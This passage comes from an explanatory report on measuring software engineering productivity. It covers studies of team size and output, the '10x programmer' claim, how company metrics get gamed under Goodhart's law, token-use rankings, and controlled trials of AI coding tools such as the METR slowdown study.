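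They proposed two explanations. One is that contributions trigger other contributions, for example when a new piece of code attracts someone who fixes a bug in it. The other is that a few people contribute far more than everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Under the second explanation, larger groups would be more productive on average, but being in a larger group would not make any individual more productive.

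Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer studied 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits by over 30,000 developers. They measured output by edit distance, roughly the number of characters that must be added, deleted or changed to turn the old code into the new. They counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as part of the team, because a developer who has not committed for that long has about a 10% chance of ever doing so again. Output per developer fell as teams grew, and no project showed a significant rise.

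Scholtes and colleagues estimate that doubling a team cuts weekly output per member by about 45%, so total output rises by only about 10%. The other group estimates that total output rises by 150%.

### How the measurements decide the answer

Suppose three core developers each make 30 commits a month, and ten occasional contributors then join and make one each. Total commits rise by 11%, from 90 to 100 a month, but commits per person fall from 30 to 7.7, even though the core developers still make 30 each.

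Commits per person also depend on the length of the window used to count the team. If the occasional contributors spread their commits evenly over a four-week month, about 5.5 people are active in any one week and make 25 commits, or 4.5 each. Dividing the same 25 commits by all 13 people who contributed during the month gives 1.9 each. Similarly, in Scholtes and colleagues' data, when a team doubles, commits fall by about 15% per developer active that week, but by about 41% per member of the 295-day team.

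A short window can bias the result the other way, because the number of active developers then depends on how busy the team is as well as on its size. Suppose a project has ten regular developers. In a quiet week, four of them make two commits each, for a total of eight. In the week before a release, all ten make six each, for a total of 60. The number of active developers is 2.5 times as high and output is 7.5 times as high, so output appears to grow much faster than the team, even though the same ten people belonged to the project in both weeks.

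The groups argued most about the unit of output, though the choice of unit turned out to matter less. Scholtes and colleagues objected that commits vary greatly in size and probably get smaller as teams grow, since developers who share code are taught to commit early and often. Counting commits would then make large teams look more productive than they are. They also argued that total commits must rise at least in proportion to the number of active developers, since each makes at least one.

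Maillart and Sornette (2019), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a reply they first posted in 2016, gave a counterexample to the second argument. Suppose the busiest developer makes 10 commits, the second 10/√2, the third 10/√3, and so on. Five developers then make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86, so five times as many developers make only 2.7 times as many commits. The counterexample is correct for up to 100 developers, but the 101st would have to make less than one commit. They also pointed out that edit distance has its own faults, because changing a single character can close a serious security hole.

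They argued mainly that the two studies had chosen different kinds of projects. Of their 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen popular projects with more than 50. In their own data, the extra gain from size faded once more than 30 to 50 people were active at a time. They concluded that both results could be right, one for small groups and the other for large ones. They also objected to using averages, because a few people do most of the work in open-source projects and hardly any contributor is close to the average.

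They also complained, less convincingly, that the 295-day definition ignores one-time contributors, who they said account for 40% of contributions. That figure is impossible if it refers to commits. The 58 projects had 30,845 developers and 581,353 commits, so one commit from every developer would make up only about 5% of the total. Scholtes and colleagues had also repeated their analysis without one-time contributors and reached the same conclusion.

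### Running each method on the other side's projects

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested the explanation about project choice. They rebuilt both methods and ran each on both sets of projects. They then corrected a bias they found in each method and ran everything again. The table shows in how many projects output grew faster than the team.

| Method | Projects | Original method | Corrected method |
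| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sornette and colleagues | Their own | 147 of 148 | 134 of 148 |
| Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues' | 55 of 58 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues' | 29 of 159 | 65 of 150 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Their own | 0 of 58 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of projects contributed to the dispute, but much less than the difference in method. Each method produced mostly the same result on the other side's projects as on its original ones. The results should have reversed if the choice of projects explained the dispute.

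The bias in Sornette and colleagues' method came from a statistical filter. They estimated the relationship between people and output separately for each 250-day period, then averaged only the estimates that differed from zero at a strict level of significance. Weak relationships rarely pass such a test, so the average left out many of the low estimates. Removing the filter lowered the exponent by about 15%.

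Scholtes and colleagues' method tended to overstate productivity at the start of a project. Developers often write code privately and then publish it in a few large commits, when the project has only one or two members. Months of earlier work then look like a few days' output from a tiny team, and productivity appears to fall afterwards. Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days of each project to avoid this.

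They also found that Sornette and colleagues had counted the files edited in each commit, although their article says they counted commits. Thomas Maillart, one of the article's three authors, confirmed this by email. The difference would help explain why their dataset appears to have 525 commits per contributor, while the other dataset has 19.

Even after both corrections, output grows faster than the team in about 85% of projects by the first method and about 37% by the second. Half of the original gap is still unexplained. One remaining difference is that the methods use five-day and 295-day definitions of a team, which seems likely to account for a good part of the unexplained half.

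### Later estimates

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) avoided some of these problems. Its authors, who include the three from the 2015 study, sampled 201 projects across the whole range of team sizes, from two people to 1,711. They measured the team and its output over the same 42-week periods, removed the largest commits, and tried eight measures of output, including commits, lines and characters. The eight measures mostly rose and fell together, and output per person fell as team size grew on all of them.

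In their main estimate, doubling a team reduces output per member by 22% to 30%. The estimate compares teams whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues and edit other people's code equally often. Adding people to a team usually changes both, so the estimate that doesn't adjust for them, a fall of 13% to 21%, may better predict what happens when a team grows.

The same relationship affects how much better tools must contribute when a company cuts staff. With A fixed, a 20% cut requires a 25% gain in output per engineer. If output per engineer rises in a smaller team as Gote and colleagues' unadjusted figures imply, the cut itself would provide part of that gain, and better tools would need to add only 16% to 20%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that output per engineer changes as a company shrinks in the same way that it varies across open-source projects of different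 sizes. A company that dismisses the only people who understand a module could do much worse.

Other findings support coordination as a cause. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer (2019), in *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net*, traced who had originally written each line that a developer changed. Developers were less productive when editing other people's code than when editing their own, and in a larger team more of the code is someone else's.

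Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the central analysis on ten of the projects, using four different programs to extract data from code histories. With all four, output per person again fell as team size grew. But one program reversed the sign of another relationship that Gote and colleagues had used in their adjustments, between output and the number of colleagues whose code a developer edits. All four programs used the same definition of a team, so the study couldn't show which definition is best.

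Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues (2019), in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, found the opposite pattern in small groups, where each member's output rose with group size. They studied two million users of GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in groups of up to 20. They counted pushes, or uploads of one or more commits, in a project's first three months. Members of two-person groups averaged about 15 pushes and members of ten-person groups about 22. The increase also appeared when they compared the same person's work in different groups, so it doesn't come only from better developers joining larger projects. It weakened in groups of more than about ten people.

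However, these users were choosing how to divide their time. Someone who spends one evening a month on a solo project and three on a popular one will make more pushes to the popular one without working any faster. All the open-source studies share this problem, since none of them records hours worked. They measure output per person, whether that person worked for a few minutes or full time. Most engineers in a company work similar hours, so enthusiasm for a popular project can't increase their hours as much.

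For a company, the evidence suggests that output per engineer falls moderately as a team grows, except perhaps in small groups, but it doesn't support a precise figure. In Gote and colleagues' data, team size alone explains less than 15% of the variation in output per person, and among small teams, output per person varies by a factor of about 10,000.

AI agents will complicate such records further, which Gut and Goldman mention as a question for future work. An agent that commits from its own account would count as another team member and lower the average, while one that commits from an engineer's account would make that engineer look more productive.

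### The "10x programmer"

Many people in the software industry believe that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others. The belief comes in large part from an experiment that was meant to compare two ways of debugging. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether programmers debug faster when they work directly with a computer (online) or when they hand in a program and wait for the results (offline). Twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs, one to solve algebra problems and one to find a way through a maze, and debugged one online and the other offline.

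Programmers generally worked faster online, but the differences between people were far larger than the difference between the methods. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. Brooks cited the experiment in *The Mythical Man-Month* and put the average ratio between the best and worst programmers' measured productivity at about ten to one.

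Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*, objected that the ratio mixes online work with offline work, and programmers who used a high-level language with others who used a low-level one, in which the same job takes more instructions. Separating these groups still leaves a ratio of somewhat over ten to one. But that ratio depends only on the fastest and slowest programmers, so one person's bad week can double it. It also tends to grow as more people are tested, even if programmers in general are no more varied.

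Prechelt therefore collected working times from many later experiments and compared a typical member of the slowest quarter with one from the fastest quarter. The slower person usually took two to four times as long, which is a large difference for people doing the same task but much less than tenfold.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to the programmer. Nichols (2019), in *The End to the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, used records from a course in which 494 programmers completed the same ten exercises. About half of the variation in productivity was between exercises by the same programmer. Someone who was very fast on one exercise could easily be ordinary on the next, so a single test tends to exaggerate lasting differences in ability.

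Short exercises may miss some of what makes an engineer valuable, such as choosing a design that saves colleagues months of work. Open-source records cover real products and show much larger gaps between contributors. A core team sometimes writes up to 90% of the code. But those records include both people who work on a project every day and people who once fixed a spelling mistake, so the gaps are a poor measure of differences in ability.

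### Predicting output from a count of people

In a large group, individual differences partly cancel out. Suppose engineers' output varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to half the average. The total output of four randomly chosen engineers would then typically differ from the expected total by 25%, and that of 100 engineers by only 5%. Headcount is therefore a much better guide to the capacity of a large department than to that of a small team. In a team of four, chance differences in who is on the team typically affect output as much as a tool that raises it by a quarter.

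This cancelling works badly if a few people do most of the work. In most of the projects they studied, Sornette and colleagues found distributions so uneven that adding more people doesn't make the average more stable. Murić and colleagues account for this with an "effective group size", which equals the number of people if everyone contributes equally and is smaller otherwise. For the 13 people in the earlier example, it is about 4.7.

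Brooks proposed "surgical teams", in which a few highly skilled developers make most of the changes and everyone else supports them. Such a team would get the most from its best people and reduce the number of people who have to coordinate. Murić and colleagues' results fit the idea, since groups of a given size did more work when a few members did most of it.

Uneven output also makes layoffs hard to interpret. If nine engineers on a team of ten each produce one unit of work and the tenth produces ten, the team produces 19 units. A 10% cut in headcount then lowers output by 5% if one of the nine leaves, but by 53% if the tenth does. Dismissing three of the nine lowers total output by 16% but raises output per engineer by 20%, from 1.9 units to 2.3. A company that had introduced an AI tool in the same month could easily credit the tool with that rise, even if nobody had used it.

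## How companies measure their own engineers, and what happens when a measure becomes a target

A company can see far more of its engineers' work than outside researchers can. It has task lists, review comments and release logs, and many companies now also log how much each engineer uses AI. Managers use these records to set budgets and judge people. Engineers know this and change how they work, which changes the records.

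### What the common measures record

Many companies count merged pull requests because the software that stores their code already records the number. This count doesn't reflect the size of each change. Tenekedjieva Haans (2025), in *What Stanford’s study of 100,000 developers reveals about AI’s real impact*, points out that a one-line fix and a week of deep redesign can each count as one pull request.

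Story points are a team's own estimates of the size of its tasks. Before starting, the team gives each task a number, often from the series 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and every couple of weeks it adds up the points it has finished. A team that usually finishes 30 points can plan about 30 for the next period. But one team may give a task three points and another team eight, so totals aren't comparable across teams, and any team can raise its total by giving its tasks more points.

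The four DORA measures, named after Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team, are how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to get from a commit to users, what share of releases cause a failure, and how long the team takes to recover from one. A team that rushes out careless releases will score better on speed but worse on stability. But the measures don't account for what the releases contain, so a team that released ten trivial changes a day without a failure would have excellent scores.

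Researchers at GitHub and Microsoft proposed the SPACE framework in 2021. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Performance means the results of the work, activity means counts such as commits, and flow means working without interruptions. A company chooses its own metrics from several of these dimensions, so that nobody interprets a count of activity on its own.

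| Measure | What it describes | Comparable across teams? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged pull requests | A person or a team | Only if the teams make changes of similar size |
| Story points | A team | No |
| DORA measures | A delivery system, or the team that runs it | Yes, for similar kinds of software |
| SPACE | A person, a team or a system, depending on the metric | Depends on the metrics chosen |

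None of these gives the Q in N = Q/A, the amount of software a company gets. Practitioners seem to know this. Respondents to a February 2026 survey (Luo and Guo, *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics*) said their companies rely widely on measures of volume, and they had only moderate confidence that current metrics reflect performance when engineers use AI.

### The 2023 dispute over measuring individuals

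*Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in August 2023, describes an approach that covers individuals as well as teams. It builds on DORA and SPACE and adds measures of wasted capacity. One is the share of time developers spend writing, building and testing code, which the best technology companies try to raise to as much as 70%. The most controversial measure, "contribution analysis", uses task-tracking data and a proprietary algorithm to assess how much each person contributes to the team's backlog.

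McKinsey reports that nearly 20 companies had used the approach, with early results such as 20% to 30% fewer defects reported by customers. It gives no comparison with similar companies that didn't use it. It also warns against simple counts, because developers judged by their number of commits may submit smaller changes more often.

One of its examples shows a weakness in contribution analysis. A company found that its most talented developers were spending a lot of time on design sessions and coordination between teams, so it changed their roles to let them write more code. That may have been the right decision, but a score based on each person's completed tasks would count time spent on design as a loss, no matter how much it helped colleagues.

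Beck and Orosz replied within weeks that nearly all of McKinsey's additions measure effort or output, the quantities easiest to fake. They argue that developers measured this way change how they work to improve their scores.

Beck's main evidence is the history of employee surveys at Facebook. For a year the surveys gave managers useful feedback. Then someone computed an overall score to show trends, the scores began to appear in performance reviews, and finally they became goals. Managers offered engineers better performance ratings in exchange for top survey scores, and directors cut teams with poor scores whether or not the cuts made sense. This is one insider's recollection, but it is believable because each step was reasonable on its own.

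Beck and Orosz prefer to hold teams accountable for outcomes, such as pleasing a customer at least once a week, but in their second article they describe people gaming outcomes too. One salesperson held back finished deals until a quarter when they were needed to meet the quota. A recruiter persuaded every candidate to accept, apparently by promising some of them bonuses ten times what they later received. The argument therefore applies to rewards attached to any measure. Beck concludes that measuring developer productivity is "not possible", but approves of engineers measuring themselves and of teams analysing their own combined data.

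The best argument for measurement is that executives still have to divide money between departments. Beck describes a board meeting at which sales asks for $20 million and promises $40 million in revenue, because each salesperson costs $500,000 and brings in $1 million. Engineering asks for more people and speaks vaguely about technical debt. Without numbers from engineering, the board has to rely on impressions, which favour whoever speaks most confidently. The argument also applies to layoffs. Beck and Orosz acknowledge that companies often choose whom to dismiss using metrics they know to be wrong, and a better metric would at least do less damage.

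The sales figure of a million dollars per salesperson is an average, so it doesn't show how much another forty salespeople would bring in. Customers are also paying for what the engineers built. Beck suggests that executives instead talk regularly with a varied group of engineers and use data as a supplement. That might work for a head of engineering, but board members would still depend on what that person tells them.

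Beck and Orosz suggest a more useful exercise, in which a company asks what would happen if engineering's share of spending rose or fell by a few percentage points. They also suggest funding several small projects and expanding the ones that show promise. These methods approximate the break-even headcount without scoring anyone.

### A model that imitates expert reviewers

A Stanford University group tried to build a measure that accounts for how hard a change was to make. Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews*, had ten experienced Java programmers each rate 70 commits on seven questions. They then trained a model to predict the ratings from features of the code, such as its complexity, structure and number of lines changed. The table shows how well the experts agreed with each other and how closely the model matched their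 average, with 1 meaning perfect agreement in both cases.

| Question about the commit | Agreement among experts | Model's correlation with experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hours including debugging and testing | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Experience of the author | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The model predicts experts' estimates of time well and their judgements of maintainability badly. Even the good results may overstate its accuracy on new code. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe training the model on nine experts' ratings and testing it on the tenth's, so it had already been trained on other ratings of the same 70 commits. Leaving some commits out of the training data and testing the model on those would have been a harder test.

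BlueOptima's *Review of “Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews”* objects that the experts were guessing. They could agree with each other and still be wrong about how long the work took, and the paper doesn't compare their estimates with recorded hours. BlueOptima also criticises the small sample, the restriction to Java and the lack of detail about the model. It sells a competing product and keeps its own algorithm secret, but its point about recorded hours is good. Tenekedjieva Haans writes that the experts' estimates tracked actual completion times in separate experiments, but gives no figures. The paper's side has commercial interests too. Denisov-Blanch co-founded the company P10Y, according to AI Engineer's *Yegor Denisov-Blanch*, and Tenekedjieva Haans works for one of its partners.

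The model became widely known when Denisov-Blanch announced that about 9.5% of more than 50,000 engineers "do virtually nothing". These "ghost engineers" scored below a tenth of the median. In 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?*, Denisov-Blanch says the group asks companies about the people it flags, and some companies reply that the person is fine. The score alone therefore can't distinguish an idle engineer from one whose work doesn't appear in commits. About 58% of the ghost engineers made fewer than three commits a month, according to yieldcode.blog, so counting commits would have found most of them.

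The model is more informative when it compares a group before and after a change. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) describes a company that gave AI tools to some of its engineers, about 350 people according to Tenekedjieva Haans. Pull requests rose by 14%, which would have looked like a success to a manager who tracked nothing else. But the model's quality score fell by 9%, and rework, meaning changes to code less than three weeks old, rose to 2.6 times its earlier level. Output after subtracting rework rose by only 1%. The case predates the coding agents of late 2025 and 2026, and the quality score depends on the kind of judgement that the 2024 model imitated worst. The rise in rework is stronger evidence because it depends mainly on the dates of changes.

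### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart originally wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control.

Suppose engineers who merge more pull requests also tend to deliver more features, at a time when nobody is paid for pull requests. If a company then asks everyone to double the number, an engineer who merges ten 60-line changes a month can split them into twenty 30-line changes and produce the same software. An engineer can also double the count honestly by spending less time on work the count leaves out, such as helping colleagues or reading their code carefully.

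### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company emailed its several hundred engineers a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure given in the email was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records, which the researchers obtained on condition of anonymity. Denisov-Blanch co-wrote the study, but it doesn't use the Stanford model.

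The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, and later Claude Code, with no limit on spending. By the end, the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Merged changes per engineer, including engineers who produced nothing in a month, rose 2.31-fold.

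To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's monthly count after first using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If one engineer goes from 20 pull requests to 26 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18%, because 1.3 divided by 1.1 is about 1.18.

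The announcement itself was followed by little change. Developers' throughput rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The study's main estimate is that AI use multiplied throughput by 1.46 in total at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for users and non-users alike, and the data can't show whether AI caused it, for example through automated review. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the company's throughput somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

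The size of the gain is uncertain even within that method. He and colleagues estimated the average effect of adoption at between 14% and 42%, depending on the statistical technique, and the results from the two strictest techniques weren't significant at the usual level. By 2026 few developers still worked without AI, so the comparison group was small. The gain was 44% in codebases created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance.

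The engineers don't seem to have reached the goal by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers worked on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But pull requests may have grown because AI writes longer code, and some of the fixes may have repaired faults it introduced. He and colleagues treat these checks as evidence against gaming, but not as evidence that the extra code was valuable.

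Code review changed much more. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total had tripled, these shares imply that roughly four times as many pull requests as before received no written comment from a human. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision than similar changes by the same author.

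He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these signals are coarse. The data don't include outages or defects that customers reported, and hard-to-maintain code may take years to cause trouble.

Goodhart's law applied here in an unusual way. The engineers apparently did more work instead of padding the count, but the count no longer measured the same thing. Nearly every pull request merged in 2024 had a human reviewer, but by April 2026 almost a third had none.

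He and colleagues conclude that adopting AI and continuing to use it raises throughput. Because this company had a generous budget and many new codebases, they consider its gains closer to an upper bound than to a typical result. They advise companies to plan over several quarters, set targets for review coverage and depth as well as throughput, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

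If pull requests were a fair measure of output, gains of 1.46 to 2.09 times would let the company cut about a third to a half of its engineers. Instead, about 50% more people were submitting code than in early 2025, because total pull requests grew by a factor 1.5 times that of pull requests per developer. Some of these people may have been managers, who increased their coding more than any other group.

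### Ranking engineers by tokens

Spending on Claude Code at this company rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Other companies began to treat such spending as an achievement. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about four characters long, so employers can easily see how many tokens each employee uses. Employees called using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing".

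A Meta employee built "Claudeonomics", which ranked more than 85,000 workers by token use and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The ranking closed in April 2026, two days after the press reported on it, with a notice on the page citing leaked data.

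Amazon had a similar ranking, called KiroRank. The company told employees that their token use wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Employees gave AI useless tasks to improve their position, and Amazon withdrew the ranking. A senior vice-president reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to a later Fortune article (2026). The same article reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token use.

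Executives had encouraged this. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia makes the chips that run AI models, so it earns more when companies use more AI. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Neither executive gave data to support a general rule.

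Token use is a worse target than pull requests because it measures spending rather than output. It is also easier to inflate, since an agent can use tokens all night unattended, while splitting a pull request takes an engineer some time.

There is a reasonable case for counting tokens for a while. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, notes that about 30% of developers have little or no trust in AI's output. A ranking by token use may push them to try it. Heavy users may also have methods worth teaching to others. But Conaway thinks the drawbacks are larger, including waste, stress and developers hiding their best techniques from the colleagues they compete with, and considers individual scores harmful. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, only 19% of respondents thought tokenmaxxing was effective.

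The 2× study gives such rankings only limited support. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their pull requests while light users gained nothing, but the study doesn't treat this as proof that AI use caused the gains. Productive engineers may use more AI because they have more work under way. A ranking would also give light users a reason to raise their token counts without merging anything more. Shopify, an e-commerce company, kept its usage figures but replaced the ranking with a plain dashboard and added automatic cut-offs for agents that run out of control.

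## Controlled experiments on AI coding tools

Company records can't easily show whether AI makes engineers more productive or productive engineers use more AI. A controlled experiment addresses this problem by randomly choosing who uses AI, or on which tasks.

### What random assignment provides

An engineer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, but researchers can compare similar groups of tasks. For example, they can toss a coin for each of 200 tasks and allow AI only if it lands heads. Because the toss doesn't depend on how hard a task is or how much the engineer likes AI, the two groups should be about equally hard on average. The average time for the tasks done without AI then estimates how long the other tasks would have taken without it, which company records don't show.

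One set may still contain harder tasks by chance. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. The interval doesn't account for people who refuse to take part or participants who hold back tasks, which became a serious problem in the most recent trials.

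A change in time per task is easy to convert into a change in headcount. If every part of the job took 20% less time, a company could do the same work with 20% fewer engineers.

### The first trials

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). A randomly chosen group could use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. Participants earned more if they finished faster, and were timed until their code passed twelve tests they could see in advance. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% (interval 21% to 89%). Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. A later trial at Google, *How much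 does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found that developers with AI were about 21% faster.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studies developers doing real work instead of a set task. It analyses trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers first and later to everyone.

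Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the chosen group signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised this to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on those who adopted Copilot because of the offer. Suppose 40% of the chosen group adopt it, nobody else does, and the chosen group completes 10% more pull requests. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the adopters must have gained about 25% (10% divided by 40%). Dividing by 40% also turns a chance difference of four percentage points between the groups into an error of ten points in the estimate, which is one reason the results are so imprecise. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

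| Company | Dates of the trial | Change in pull requests among adopters | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. The combined figure is good evidence that Copilot raised the number of pull requests, but poor evidence of how much. The effect on quality is also uncertain, because reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests, while at Accenture the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%.

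Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI assistants and wanted one. Accenture abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from that trial was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very large margin of error. Including it would lower the combined gain to 21%.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, designed a trial with real tasks and a measure that AI couldn't inflate. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. A typical participant had worked on their project for five years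 and made 1,500 commits to it.

Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting large jobs into pieces of two hours or less. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. Since developers had defined the task before the toss, writing longer code or splitting the work into more pull requests couldn't make AI look better.

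On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could still use search engines. They usually recorded their screens, submitted each change for the project's normal review, and reported the time they had spent before and after the review.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to 246 tasks, 136 of which allowed AI:

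log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. Including F adjusts for the task's difficulty. Before this adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder. After the adjustment, β is about 0.17, which means tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%).

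The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing the study they thought it had reduced their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts, whom METR paid for accurate forecasts, had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The developers were wrong about the effect of AI, but they could tell fairly well which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

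The evidence of a slowdown is fairly weak, since the confidence interval nearly reaches zero and the study had only 16 developers. The evidence that they misjudged AI is much stronger, because the 20% reduction they estimated is far outside the interval. METR (2025) reports that its staff considered presenting the result only as a gap between expectation and reality, without dwelling on whether AI sped developers up or slowed them down.

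A manager who trusted these developers' estimates would have concluded that four people with AI could do the work of five, when the measured times imply that it would have taken six people with AI. Developers can also underestimate AI's effect. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial estimated a 35% productivity gain, which corresponds to about 26% less time, but the measured reduction was 56%. Because the errors run in both directions, no standard correction can make developers' estimates accurate.

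### Objections to the slowdown result

Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer worked on a problem with AI for at least an hour before discarding the result and solving the problem by hand.

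The developers were free to stop using AI, but they believed it was helping even though it slowed them down, and some found the work less tiring. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor.

Some critics blame the slowdown on lack of practice, because more than half of the developers had never used Cursor. But those who had used it before were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody seemed to improve much over the first 30 to 50 hours. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduced the apparent gain among experienced users from about 25% to about zero.

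The tools were also limited. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that developers worked interactively with a fairly weak agent instead of leaving it to work alone. Becker and colleagues say that most of the models were among the best available at the time, but acknowledge that more reliable models or better ways of using them could speed up the same developers. This is a good reason not to apply the 19% to later tools, but it doesn't show that the measurement was wrong.

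Developers may also have done more on the tasks with AI, for example by adding tests they would otherwise have skipped. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the rest. Becker and colleagues leave this question open.

The evidence against problems with the data is stronger. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the times developers reported. Developers used forbidden AI tools in only three of the 54 recordings checked. A few developers didn't finish all their tasks, but the slowdown was 21% among those who did.

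The most common objection is that 16 experts on huge, old codebases aren't typical, and Becker and colleagues agree. AI slowed developers down more on kinds of tasks they already knew well. They relied on undocumented knowledge that the AI lacked, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older data. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. It also fits the earlier trials, in which less experienced developers gained more. Peng and colleagues' task was a small program of a kind that had probably appeared many times in AI models' training data.

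The setting matters for staffing decisions because a company that cuts the team behind an old product would probably want to keep the engineers who know it best, and those engineers seem to have been the ones AI helped least in early 2025.

### Why the follow-up trial broke down

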